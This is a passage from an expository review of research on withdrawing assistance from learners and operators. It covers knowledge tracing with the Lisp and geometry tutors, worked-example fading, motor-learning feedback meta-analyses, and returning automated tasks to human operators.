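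Corbett and colleagues describe a study in which 25 students worked through five sections of the Lisp tutor to the 0.95 threshold and then took tests without its help. The model predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86% on three tests, and the students averaged 88%, 81% and 81%. The model was less accurate at predicting which students would score higher. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.24 on the easy first test, too weak to distinguish from chance, and rose to 0.66 on the last.

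Of these students, 56% got at least 90% of the test exercises right, compared with 24% of a group that did only the required problems. But those who worked to mastery also did an average of 29 problems beyond the 38 required, so good estimates, more practice, or both could explain the difference.

The predictions were consistently a little too high. After two follow-up studies, the researchers concluded that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. The tutor displayed a bar for each skill and ticked it once the student had mastered the skill, so a student could get a step right by choosing an operator that had no tick yet. The overestimates were larger for students who knew fewer of the underlying facts (a correlation of −0.63). Lower motivation did not fit the results, because the students who scored below their predictions spent longer on the test than the more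 successful ones. Forgetting did not fit either, because the size of the error was unrelated to how long before the test students had covered the material.

Even an accurate record of answers without hints can therefore overstate what someone will do elsewhere. A bigger problem with using the method on trained workers is that the standard version does not account for forgetting, so an estimate of 0.98 in January is still 0.98 in June even if the person never does the task in between. That is tolerable for a course of a few weeks, but not for a skill with a half-life of months.

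### Probes and other signals

The most direct remedy is a short unaided probe, a task that the person does with the assistance switched off. A fading rule can remove help from one task in five and base its decision mainly on those tasks. Three correct probes, spread over fifteen tasks, would be enough to pass 0.95 in the example above.

Knowledge tracing can work from three answers only because it models the skill as one small rule that a student either knows or does not. Reviewing contracts takes more than one such rule. A few probes can reveal a serious loss of skill, but they cannot show that a person is highly reliable. Someone with a true success rate of only 55% would pass five probes in a row about one time in twenty. Ruling out a success rate below 95% with the same one-in-twenty risk of error takes 59 passes in a row.

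Probes also have to resemble the work the person will do alone, or people will be able to score well with the same shortcuts that worked with the tutor. Removing help suddenly, as in Liu's experiments, may lower scores for reasons other than skill. Announcing the probe avoids the surprise, but people may try harder than usual.

Asking people how good they are is much easier than testing them, but *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with support and are then tested without it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised scores by about 3 points, while people overestimated their performance by about 4 points.

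Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025), in *RecQuest*, asked people to rate their knowledge of products such as laptops and running shoes and tested them on 30 factual statements. Self-ratings correlated only weakly with test scores. The participants then used a chatbot to find a product that fitted a story. Self-rated novices found the right one 44% of the time and self-rated experts 36%. The researchers take this as evidence that less competent people are overconfident, but that probably reads too much into it. The success rate differed far more between products than between these groups, and people who did well on the factual test succeeded only slightly more often than those who did badly (40% against 36%). The weak correlation between self-ratings and test scores is a more useful result than the difference between novices and experts.

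People sometimes judge their own abilities well. Participants in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) accurately predicted how long simple tasks would take them alone, though they underestimated how long the tasks would take with AI. Predicting your speed on an easy task is very different from judging whether you could debug a program, but the finding suggests that self-assessment is more trustworthy for familiar work that people have recently done unaided.

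Response time is easy to collect but hard to interpret. A quick, correct, unaided answer is a good sign, and the students who fell short in the Lisp tests were also slow. But when a chatbot is available, the quickest way to answer is to copy from it, and a long silence is as ambiguous as it was for QUADRATIC.

Students are less likely to guess a correct explanation than a correct answer. Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2008), in *Worked Examples and Tutored Problem Solving*, used a geometry tutor that required students to name the theorem behind each step. The tutor ran knowledge tracing on whether the student named the right theorem, and used the estimate to decide when to stop showing worked steps. This catches a student who finds the right angle for the wrong reason. But choosing a theorem from a glossary is much easier than explaining an argument, and free-text explanations are no better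 evidence if a language model might have written them.

### Predicting how an operator will cope

Operators of automated systems may go for hours without giving a response that can be scored, so researchers have looked at the operator's state instead. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) studied simulated air traffic control. An automated aid detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft, but it sometimes missed one, and participants then had to step in. Participants periodically rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation. The researchers compared each person's ratings with that person's own average to see whether changes predicted how well they would respond to the next failure.

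When people's trust rose above their usual level, they responded more slowly to the next failure, but only if their average trust was at or above the group average. People who were less tired than the group on average responded faster after feeling more tired than usual, the opposite of what most designers would expect. Workload had no effect.

Triggers like Chu and Rouse's, which hand work over according to how busy the operator is, may still prevent overload, but the workload result gives no reason to think that they pick moments when the operator is ready to take over. Trust looks more promising, perhaps because people who trust the automation more check it less. However, a system would need several earlier ratings from each operator to establish what is high for that person, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest such a system as a future possibility but did not test one. Trust ratings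 also reflect attention more than skill. An operator whose trust is at its usual level may respond promptly and still do the wrong thing, so these ratings can supplement probes but not replace them.

### Estimating knowledge from conversations

People who use a language model often leave a long written record of their questions and mistakes, which a tutor might use to estimate what they know. Few tutors do so explicitly. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, examined about 88 studies of language-model tutoring. In 20 of them the tutor modelled the learner's state, and in 14 of those 20 it used this to choose what to do next.

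*Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to knowledge tracing. A language model uses the conversation so far to estimate the student's ability and the difficulty of the tutor's next question. The further ability exceeds difficulty, the more likely a correct answer. On real conversations from a mathematics platform, the model correctly predicted whether the next answer would be right 64% of the time. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it rated the correct one as more likely to be right in about 65% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Older methods that use only the sequence of right and wrong answers scored 52% to 56% on this second measure. The new method reached 77% with students simulated by GPT-3.5, which is a reason not to judge such systems on simulated students. All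 these predictions are for answers given in conversation with a tutor, which is still assisted work.

Records of how much and in what way students use a chatbot seem to be even less helpful for estimating what they can do alone. Dong, Buchakjian-Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance*, used 175 student records from a university course, with features such as the number of prompts, their length and the share that asked the model to write something. Their best model predicted exam results with an average error of 6.91 points, compared with 6.95 for guessing the median score for everybody. The features did not include a judgement of what each student had understood, so the content of the messages may still be worth reading.

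Attempts to estimate people's knowledge from the content of what they say have not gone well so far. Kostric and colleagues had language models sort their participants into novices, intermediates and experts from the product conversations. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 52%, depending on the model and the prompt. The researchers defined intermediates as roughly the middle 60%, so labeling everyone intermediate would probably have been more accurate than any of the models. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, gave seven models the Slack messages of a company's staff and compared the models' estimates with 27 people's ratings of their own knowledge. The best model was off by 21 points out of 100 on average, and the GPT models did considerably worse. Having more messages from a person improved the estimates very little. Some of the error may come from people misjudging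 their own knowledge.

A system can estimate a user's expertise more accurately by asking questions than by only reading what the user writes. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) built a system that asks the user one or two short questions before estimating which of five levels of expertise they have. Without the questions, accuracy was 16% to 20%, no better than chance. After an average of 1.2 questions, accuracy with human participants was 56% to 77%, depending on the model and the set of topics.

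The comparison somewhat overstates how well the method works. Participants played a level of expertise that the researchers had assigned, using a list of what someone at that level would know, and the opening queries came from exam datasets, so their wording could not reveal that level. Real novices are also less consistent than people playing novices. Asking follow-up questions still makes sense because, as Cao and Huang point out, anyone can look like an expert by pasting a jargon-filled query from the web. The follow-up questions in effect test what the user knows without help, provided the user doesn't get the answers from a chatbot.

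Many of these experiments used small or older models, and newer ones will probably extract more from the same text. But if the assistant did all the work in a conversation, even newer models will have very little evidence about what the user could have done.

### Withdrawing help too early or too late

Estimates of what a person can do alone will sometimes be too high or too low. If an estimate is too high, help is withdrawn too early, and the person fails at tasks they could have learned from with support. They may practise a mistaken method or give up, and in real work someone bears the consequences. Early withdrawal usually shows quickly. Errors jump at the step where the help used to be, pauses lengthen, and people ask for the help back or skip the task.

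If help ends too late, the person misses practice they were ready for and may come to depend on the help. Unneeded support can also hinder learning. Salden and colleagues cite evidence that worked examples, which help beginners, help more advanced learners less than solving problems does. Late withdrawal is much easier to miss than early withdrawal because the work stays correct. A designer might notice that people answer before they have had time to read the hint, or never open it. Otherwise, only a probe will reveal the problem. The person may pass easily, which suggests they have been ready for weeks, or do far worse than they did with help, which suggests they have been depending on it.

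Withdrawing help too early is more visible than withdrawing it too late, so the people who run such systems hear complaints about the first and almost none about the second. If they adjust the withdrawal rule in response to complaints, they will keep help on for longer and longer.

Comparing the harm of withdrawing help too early with the harm of withdrawing it too late gives a better threshold. Let *m* be the probability that a person no longer needs help, *E* the harm of removing help from someone who still needs it, and *W* the harm of leaving it in place for someone who does not. Removing help is worthwhile when *mW* is greater than (1 − *m*)*E*, or when *m* is greater than *E* / (*E* + *W*). A threshold of 0.95 therefore makes sense if early withdrawal is 19 times as harmful as late withdrawal. That ratio may be reasonable when a student is about to leave a topic for good, but it is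 strange for a single hint that the tutor can restore a minute later.

The geometry tutor of Salden and colleagues was less demanding. It stopped showing a worked step once the estimate reached 0.7 and brought the step back if the estimate later fell below 0.5. The gap between the thresholds keeps help from switching on and off after every answer. With the parameters from the earlier example, two correct unaided answers would remove the help, and it would take two errors in a row to restore it.

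Help can also be withdrawn in stages, which makes each mistake smaller. *Bridging Skills and Scenarios* (Soennecken, Schütt and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that generates computer-networking exercises from a proficiency score between 0 and 100. For each setting the program blanks out, the learner fills in one value if the score is 50 or below, two if it is between 50 and 75, and all of them if it is higher. When a setting depends on several skills, the program uses the lowest score, so a learner who is good at most of them still gets support for the weak one.

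Limited lesson time can force students to move on before they reach a mastery threshold. In the high schools that Corbett and colleagues describe, students had a fixed number of lessons with the tutor, so the designers capped the number of problems in each section and moved students on when they reached the cap. At one Pittsburgh school, on average, only 18% of students had mastered every skill in a section before they left it.

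## Withdrawing help from a learner step by step

Even with a rough estimate of what a student can do alone, a tutoring program still has to choose which part of the help to remove first, how fast to remove the rest, and what to do when the student fails. Researchers have studied these choices most closely with worked examples, which are complete solutions whose steps the program removes one at a time.

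### From a worked example to an unaided solution

Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) taught high-school students to calculate the total resistance of a parallel circuit, in which every component has its own direct connection to the battery. Suppose someone connects two loudspeakers in this way, with resistances of 16 and 8 ohms, to a 6-volt battery. The solution has three steps:

1. Divide the voltage by each resistance to get the current through each speaker: 6 / 16 = 0.375 amps and 6 / 8 = 0.75 amps.
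2. Add the currents: 0.375 + 0.75 = 1.125 amps.
3. Divide the voltage by the total current: 6 / 1.125 = 5.33 ohms.

With the first problem, the student only reads. The second might have bulbs of 10 and 20 ohms on the same battery. The program prints the two currents (0.6 and 0.3 amps) and their total (0.9 amps), and the student divides 6 by 0.9 to get 6.67 ohms. The third might have resistances of 12 and 6 ohms and a 12-volt battery. The program prints only the separate currents, 1 amp and 2 amps, so the student must add them and then divide 12 by 3. In the fourth, the student gets the resistances and the voltage and does everything else alone.

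Backward fading removes the last step first, while forward fading starts with the first step. Reisslein and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which students generally learned more from backward fading. A likely reason is that students take on each new step with correct numbers in front of them and finish the problem every time. With forward fading, they have to begin a kind of problem they have never finished.

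Backward fading spreads practice unevenly, though. If a program removes one step every two problems over a set of eight, the student does the last step six times, the middle step four times and the first step only twice. This hardly matters in the circuit problem, where the first and last steps apply the same law, but it would matter in an algebra word problem, where the first step, turning a story into an equation, is usually the hardest. A program can avoid this by removing help skill by skill, wherever the skill comes up. The geometry tutor of Salden and colleagues removed help theorem by theorem.

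The educational psychologists Alexander Renkl and Robert Atkinson did much of the early work on faded examples. Teachers could already use example–problem pairs, in which a student reads a complete example and then solves a complete problem. *Measuring Learning Progress via Self-Explanations versus Problem Solving* (Otieno, Schwonke and colleagues, 2011) reports that Renkl and his colleagues showed in several experiments that students learned more than with these pairs when the worked steps were removed gradually, in a fixed order. Both methods mix reading with solving, so the gradual transition itself seems to help.

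### Why help can turn into a hindrance

A novice solving a complete problem tends to compare what the question gives with what it asks for, and to look for any operation that narrows the gap. This can produce the right answer, but keeping track of the starting point, the goal and the gap between them takes up a lot of working memory, which leaves little for understanding why the method works. A worked example removes the need to search, so the student can concentrate on the reasoning.

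The advantage shrinks as the student improves, and it can reverse. Kalyuga and colleagues named this the expertise reversal effect in 2003. A student who already understands a rule gains more from applying it and finding out whether the result was right than from reading somebody else's solution again.

An experiment can therefore find no average benefit from a form of help that does a lot for half the class and slows down the other half. A designer who finds that a kind of help works for beginners has also learned very little about whether to keep it in week six.

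The expertise reversal effect implies that help should decrease, but it does not determine when. In 2007, Koedinger and Aleven described the general problem as the assistance dilemma. Too much help deprives students of practice, and too little leaves them floundering, so the balance has a large effect on learning. Salden and colleagues point out that theories of learning include no criteria for when to give information and when to withhold it. A threshold based on the harms of withdrawing help too early or too late does not resolve the dilemma, because somebody has to quantify those harms. In practice, designers pick a schedule that looks sensible and test it against another.

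### Fixed schedules and schedules that respond to errors

A fixed schedule removes the same help at the same point for every student. An adaptive schedule removes help only after the student succeeds, and may restore it after a failure. Reisslein and colleagues compared a fixed schedule with an adaptive one that could restore help. The table shows which of the three circuit steps a student had to solve in each problem.

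| Problem | Fixed schedule | Adaptive, no errors | Adaptive, one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None |
| 2 | None | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 (wrong) and 3 |
| 4 | 3 | All | 3 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | All | 2 and 3 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | All | All |
| 7 | All | All | All |
| 8 | All | All | All |

The student in the last column gets step 2 wrong in the third problem. The program shows the correct answer, works out step 2 again in the fourth problem, and leaves it to the student in the fifth. Even so, the student reaches a complete problem sooner than anyone on the fixed schedule.

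The researchers randomly assigned 65 students, with an average age of 14.6 and no earlier knowledge of the topic, to the two schedules. Everyone practiced on at most eight problems for at most 20 minutes, then did six problems on paper. Three of these resembled the practice problems, and on them the adaptive group averaged 94.9 and the fixed group 86.8. The effect size *f* was 0.36, where 0.25 is medium and 0.40 is large. The other three tested transfer, meaning the use of the same knowledge in a different kind of problem. Students had to find the total current from the resistances and the current through one component. On these problems, the adaptive group averaged 20.2 and the fixed group 6.9 (*f* = 0.38).

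That is a good result for a lesson of less than half an hour, especially as the adaptive group spent nearly two minutes less on practice. On the familiar problems, the whole gain came from the 29 students with lower school grades, who averaged 94.6 with adaptive fading and 77.1 with fixed fading. Students with higher grades did equally well with either, but their scores were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have shown an improvement. Both groups scored poorly on the transfer problems, so even with adaptive fading, most students could not solve a changed problem.

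The students did the familiar problems right after the lesson, so their scores don't show how much they would have remembered a week later, even though the researchers call these problems a measure of retention.

The adaptive schedule also started sooner, but students in the adaptive group seem more likely to have benefited from seeing a step again just after missing it than from the faster pace. They did not attempt significantly more steps themselves (12.1 on average, against 11.4 in the fixed-schedule group), and the weaker students, who had least to gain from a faster pace, improved the most on the familiar problems. Still, the experiment compared adaptive fading with only one fixed schedule, and a better fixed schedule might have closed part of the gap.

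### Adaptive fading in the geometry tutor

Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010), in *The expertise reversal effect and worked examples in tutored problem solving*, report a laboratory experiment and a classroom experiment with the Cognitive Tutor, a program that gives students hints and feedback on every step. They compared three versions of the tutor. In the first, students solved every step with the tutor's usual help. The other two began with worked examples and faded them, one in a fixed order and the other according to the tutor's knowledge-tracing estimates.

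This was a harder test than most because it asked whether faded examples add anything to a tutor that is already helpful. Students without worked examples could still ask for a hint at any point, and the last hint gave the answer. Schwonke and colleagues had found in 2007 that fixed fading in this setting improved transfer and saved time.

The laboratory experiment took place in Freiburg with 57 students, 19 for each version. The fixed and adaptive versions began with the same six fully worked problems and could differ only in the last five. On a transfer test straight after practice, the adaptive group scored 52% and the other two groups 41% each. A week later, the adaptive group scored 49% and the others 38% each. In a later reanalysis, Otieno and colleagues put the adaptive group's advantage over the other two combined at 0.49 standard deviations immediately and 0.59 after a week.

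This is stronger evidence than the circuit experiment because it includes a delayed test. But a gain of 11 percentage points is surprisingly large for a change that could affect only 15 steps. By Otieno's figures, the difference on the immediate test is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that adaptive fading does no harm.

The classroom experiment involved 51 ninth-graders at a vocational school near Pittsburgh, who used the tutor for two hours a week over three weeks. In all three versions, the tutor kept giving extra problems until it estimated that the student had mastered every theorem. Many students missed tests, and only 20 took all three. The researchers found no difference between the adaptive group and the others right after the course. On a test three weeks later, with data from 35 students, the adaptive group averaged 12.8 points and the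 other two groups together averaged 8.7, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The adaptive group clearly beat the students who had only solved problems, but it did not differ significantly from the group with fixed fading.

These figures only partly support the journal article's summary, which describes both experiments as evidence that adaptive fading works better than fixed fading, and fixed fading better than problem solving alone. In the laboratory averages from Salden and colleagues' earlier conference paper, the fixed-fading and problem-solving groups tied on both tests. A statistical test can find a trend across three groups even when two of them are equal, if the third is far enough ahead. The two experiments are fairly good evidence that adaptive fading works better than tutored problem solving, but only the laboratory experiment supports it over fixed fading. They offer little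 evidence that fixed fading works better than a good tutor with no worked examples.

Salden and colleagues suggest that the fixed schedule in the classroom may already have been close to the best, since students on both schedules saw about the same number of worked steps. The extra problems for students who had not mastered a theorem could also have made the groups' results more similar. If so, a designer who already requires mastery before students move on may gain less from adaptive fading than one who doesn't.

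The Freiburg data also bear on what an adaptive schedule should respond to. Otieno and colleagues compared students' errors in explaining the steps, by naming the theorems, with their errors in the numerical answers. Explanation errors correlated at −0.65 with scores on similar problems straight afterwards, and answer errors at −0.34. For quite different problems a week later, the correlations were −0.49 and −0.12. Part of this difference may arise because two of the three groups had many answers printed for them, which left fewer answers from which to judge those students. Still, the pattern favours a tutor that fades help when students can explain a step over one that fades it when they get the right number.

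These experiments don't show whether restoring help matters, because both teams' adaptive schedules could restore it and neither team tested a version that only removed it. Restoring help is an obvious way to limit the damage from a wrong estimate, and the weaker students in the circuit experiment seem to have benefited from it. But students who would rather read than work could deliberately make mistakes to get the worked steps back, and these short experiments would probably not reveal that.

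### Does fading make a skill last?

The experiments described so far compared different ways of moving learners to unaided work. No group kept all its worked steps until the end, so the experiments cannot show that withdrawing help makes people remember better. The main argument that it does comes from research on how people learn movements, known as motor learning.

The argument goes back to the guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni and colleagues published in 1984. For example, two people might learn to throw a ball at a target behind a curtain, one hearing after every throw how far it missed and the other only after every third throw. The first person can correct every throw and so does better during practice, but may come to depend on the feedback and never learn how a good throw feels. According to the hypothesis, the second person therefore does better once the feedback stops.

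Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Scaffolding to Internalization*, tested a similar idea with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Rescuers should press the chest 5 to 6 centimetres deep, 100 to 120 times a minute. The researchers built a training dummy with an air cylinder in its chest. The chest became easier to push down if a trainee pressed too lightly, and stiffer if they pressed too hard. When the trainee's rhythm was wrong, the cylinder pulsed at the right speed. A headset projected a coloured ring over the trainee's hands. The ring's colour showed the depth, and the pattern around its edge showed the rate.

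One group had all this support for three rounds of practice. Another group had it in stages. After a first stage with full support, the ring appeared only when performance slipped, and the cylinder pushed less strongly. In the last stage, trainees got only a flashing text label and a single pulse when they went wrong. Everyone took a test without support straight after practice and again 30 days later. These are the percentages of compressions at the correct depth:

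| | Constant support | Faded support |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, unaided | 33.0% | 31.9% |
| First practice round | 67.8% | 60.1% |
| Third practice round | 88.4% | 75.0% |
| Straight after practice, unaided | 81.8% | 78.5% |
| 30 days later, unaided | 73.0% | 74.8% |

The results for rate followed the same pattern. Constant support led by 85.1% to 82.6% straight after practice, but faded support led by 79.7% to 77.9% a month later. The guidance hypothesis predicts this reversal, which appeared here in a skill that people need to remember. All the participants came back for the second test. Nine of the 12 people with faded support said that they had come to rely more on bodily sensations, while people with constant support mostly remembered the system's cues.

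The evidence is weaker than it looks because each group had only 12 people, mostly medical students, and the faded group led by 1.8 percentage points on both measures after a month. One person in that group scoring 22 points higher than expected would be enough to produce that lead.

The statistical analysis makes this lead look much more impressive because Dong and colleagues adjusted the 30-day scores for the scores straight after practice. In effect, they compared people who left the laboratory with the same score. That is a fair way to study forgetting, and the faded group did forget less, losing 3.7 points on depth while the group with constant support lost 8.8. But the group with constant support had scored higher straight after practice, partly because of its training, and the adjustment removes that advantage. An instructor mainly wants to know who will do better CPR next month, and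 at 30 days the groups were almost level.

The same adjustment led to an odd result elsewhere in the study. In the first sub-study, which had four groups, people who had both the ring and the cylinder got 73.0% of compressions to the correct depth after 30 days, while people who had only an ordinary screen got 49.7%. Yet the adjusted analysis of 30-day depth found no significant main effect of either aid, only an interaction between them. Because the adjustment can make a 23-point difference nearly disappear, it is not a good guide to how much people retained.

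Another difficulty is that Dong's team compared the faded group with the best of the four groups from the first sub-study, rather than training a new group with constant support. They say they randomly divided all 60 participants into five groups, but the faded group used the combination of aids that had done best in the other four, so it presumably trained later. Both groups should also have had the same full support in the first practice round, yet the constant-support group was already 7.7 points ahead on depth. This early gap mainly shows how much two groups of 12 can differ for reasons unrelated to fading, although if the constant-support group learned faster, the faded group's later lead is more impressive than it seems.

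The schedule was predefined, although the researchers call their method "stage-adaptive". Everyone moved to the next stage after the same number of rounds, however well they were doing, and the system responded to errors only within a stage. At best, the study supports a well-designed fixed schedule, and it does not show whether an adaptive one would do better.

In CPR training, the quality of the support seems to matter far more than its timing. After a month, trainees who had both aids did much better than those who had only a screen, whether or not the aids were gradually withdrawn.

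### The wider record on reduced feedback

Textbooks on motor learning present the guidance hypothesis as a basic principle. In *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning*, McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022) pooled results from 61 papers, with 2,228 participants, comparing feedback after every attempt with less frequent feedback. They found no significant effect of reducing feedback on performance during practice, immediately afterwards or later. They also found no significant change in the effect between the early and delayed tests, although the hypothesis predicts a reversal.

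A preregistered analysis of a smaller set of experiments comes a little closer to the prediction. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* covers 37 studies with 1,145 participants. Reduced feedback gave an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations straight after practice and 0.21 on delayed tests, usually about a day later. The difference is in the predicted direction, but chance could easily explain it (*p* = 0.47).

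The hypothesis could still be true despite these results. McKay and colleagues judged the experiments severely underpowered, meaning they had too few participants to detect an effect of a realistic size. The 37 studies averaged 31 people each. If the true advantage is 0.21 standard deviations, a single experiment would need more than 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With so many small experiments, some will find large effects in either direction by chance, and textbook writers can end up citing the ones that support the hypothesis.

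Publication bias makes this worse, because journals are more likely to print small studies with striking results than small studies without them. The best estimate of its size comes from a related topic, self-controlled practice, in which learners make some decisions about their own practice, such as when to receive feedback. McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) found substantial selection in which experiments were published. After correcting for it, they estimated a benefit of 0.11 standard deviations and concluded that researchers could not yet distinguish it from zero. The correction may differ for reduced feedback, but the field and its practices are similar.

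The reversal may also occur only under some conditions. In an earlier meta-analysis, Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) could not confirm it as a general phenomenon. They found it only with particular laboratory tasks, extensive practice, and learning to adjust some feature of a movement the person could already make, such as its force or timing. CPR compressions fit the last condition quite well, but three short rounds are not extensive practice.

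The two meta-analyses weaken the main theoretical argument for fading but do not test fading directly, because feedback can be reduced without being faded. A learner who gets feedback on half the attempts from start to finish has less help than usual, but the amount of help stays constant.

### The wider record on computer-based scaffolds

Brian Belland and his colleagues examined fading more directly in a series of meta-analyses of computer-based scaffolds for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Their conclusions changed as they added studies. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2014) covered 35 studies and found that scaffolds that changed with the student's performance had significantly larger effects than scaffolds that faded on a fixed schedule. *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding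 in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2015) found that scaffolds that never faded also did better than those that faded on a fixed schedule, and advised designers to avoid fixed schedules. Fading or its absence seemed to account for 30% of the variation in results.

The full analysis, *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), pooled 333 outcomes from 144 experimental studies. Across all kinds, scaffolds improved results by a substantial average of 0.46 standard deviations, but whether the scaffold changed over time made no significant difference. Among the scaffolds that did change, the rule behind the change made no significant difference either, so the analysis did not confirm the earlier advantage of adaptive over fixed fading.

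This is the largest body of evidence on the question, and it counts against the view that fading is essential, but it is not conclusive. It compares different studies, and those with fading scaffolds may have differed from the rest in their subjects, students or course length. More importantly, these scaffolds helped students with open-ended problems, which have no fixed list of steps to remove. Fading a prompt such as "What evidence supports your claim?" is very different from fading the last line of a calculation.

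Even so, the null result makes it hard to generalise from the experiments with worked examples. Adaptive fading worked better than fixed fading for students learning to calculate resistance, and for students learning four geometry theorems in a laboratory. Both tasks break down into steps with right and wrong answers, so the program could identify which step a student had got wrong and show it again. Where a program can't identify the wrong step, an adaptive schedule has little to adapt to and may well perform no better than a fixed one.

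Newer studies have mostly left the question open. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, which is typical of work with language models, describes a nine-week study that compared kinds of coaching prompt but did not vary how fast the help faded.

A designer can have a good reason to fade help even if fading doesn't improve memory, because help takes money and attention. The null results are encouraging for this purpose. Marschall and colleagues interpret the lack of harm from reduced feedback as a relief for teachers, who do not have to comment on every attempt. An instructor with twelve trainees can watch each of them part of the time without much fear that the rest of their practice is wasted.

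## Returning an automated task to a trained operator

A trained operator could already do the task when the machine took it over, so there are no worked steps to fade. The designer has to decide when the operator should get the task back, for how long, and who or what makes that decision. Most of the evidence comes from research on adaptive automation, but most of that research had a different aim, which limits how much of it applies here.

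### Relieving an operator and keeping one in practice

Chu and Rouse's computer took over tasks when the operator's queue became too long, and most adaptive automation since has worked the same way. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the goal as less automation when the operator's workload is low and more when it is high. This protects operators from overload, but it also means they practise the automated tasks mostly when their workload is low.

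Suppose a control-room operator has two hard hours each morning while the plant starts up, then an easy afternoon. Under a workload rule, the machine controls the pumps in the morning and returns them to the operator after lunch. The operator practises every day, but never in the conditions where a failure of the automation would be hardest to handle. As the operator's skill slips, the same work could become more of a strain, so the system would take over sooner and the operator would lose more practice. This is a deduction from the rule, not an experimental result, but it resembles the drift in Huang and Vishnoi's model, in which people delegate more as they fall behind the machine.

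Similar equipment can be used to relieve overloaded operators or to keep them involved. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016), Aricò, Borghini and colleagues used EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to turn on automation when air traffic controllers were overloaded. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* (2019) describes a system for controllers who mostly watch the automation and may lose track of the traffic.

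A low score can also lead to either more or less automation. In several drone-control experiments that O'Hara and Higgins review, the score measured how well operators were doing the work, and the system added automation when it fell. In the best-known experiment on task return, the score measured how well people were monitoring a machine doing the task, and people with low scores got the task back.

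### Ten minutes with the engine gauges

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports an experiment in which participants worked on a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. They used a joystick to keep a moving marker on target (a tracking task) and managed the fuel supply. Automation monitored the engine for faults, but it sometimes failed, and participants then had to notice the faults themselves. The groups differed only in whether the automation or the participants monitored the engine during ten minutes in the middle of the second session.

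| Minutes | Scheduled return | Return after poor monitoring | No return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | Automation | Automation | Automation |
| 40–50 | Participant | Participant, if earlier monitoring fell short of a set standard | Automation |
| 50–90 | Automation | Automation | Automation |

During the first 40 minutes, all the groups were poor at detecting automation failures. After the ten minutes of manual monitoring, both groups that had been given the task back detected significantly more. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%. If that is a relative gain, someone who had been catching 30 failures in 100 would now catch about 50 and still miss the other half.

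The result is encouraging because the benefit of returning the engine task to the operators lasted after the automation had taken it back. The return also took only 10 of the 90 minutes, so the automation still monitored the engine for the other 80, a delegation share of about 0.89.

People picked for their low scores tend to improve anyway, since some of them were just having a bad spell. This could have exaggerated the benefit for the group whose return depended on poor monitoring. It doesn't explain why the scheduled group also improved, because that group included both good and bad monitors. A return can therefore help even when the operator's performance isn't measured.

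It is less clear why the ten minutes helped. The comparison groups had no break in their routine, so the benefit could have come from doing the engine task or from any change that made people more alert. The participants were also not professional pilots, and the researchers followed them for only 40 minutes afterwards. O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with automation failures.

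One explanation for why a return restores attention is that taking tasks back from time to time may improve what operators know and remember about the automation's behaviour. Farrell and Lewandowsky suggested this in 2000, according to O'Hara and Higgins, whose review also describes a study by Ryser (2003) that fits the idea. In that study, trainee operators of a simulated methanol plant understood the automation's role better if they had worked with it at varying levels than if they had worked mainly by hand or mainly with high automation.

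The other explanation is that people stop checking a machine that always behaves the same way. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes a test of this in which 24 adults monitored gauges for twelve ten-minute blocks. Each block had 16 faults. For half the participants, the automation caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the rest, the number alternated between 14 and 9.

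People with the alternating automation were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People with constant automation kept missing many more, and it made no difference whether their automation was fairly good or quite bad. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the people with constant automation improved but still did not catch up.

So variation kept people alert even though nobody had taken the task back before that final stage. Returning a task might work the same way, by breaking up a routine. If operators need fresh knowledge of the machine, they have to do the task themselves, but if they only need variety, changing what they check or how the display looks might be enough, without deliberately making good automation fail more often.

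### Schedules and short cycles

A fixed schedule gives every operator some manual work, including people who are getting worse at the task without knowing it. It needs no sensors, and everybody knows when the next turn is. O'Hara and Higgins do not count it as adaptive automation, because nothing in the situation triggers the change. They warn that a schedule could reduce automation just as workload is rising.

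Switching can also interrupt a person's train of thought. In a 2007 experiment that the review describes, students played Tetris with an aid that sometimes showed where the falling block would land. Switching the aid either on or off at preset times disrupted their mental rotation.

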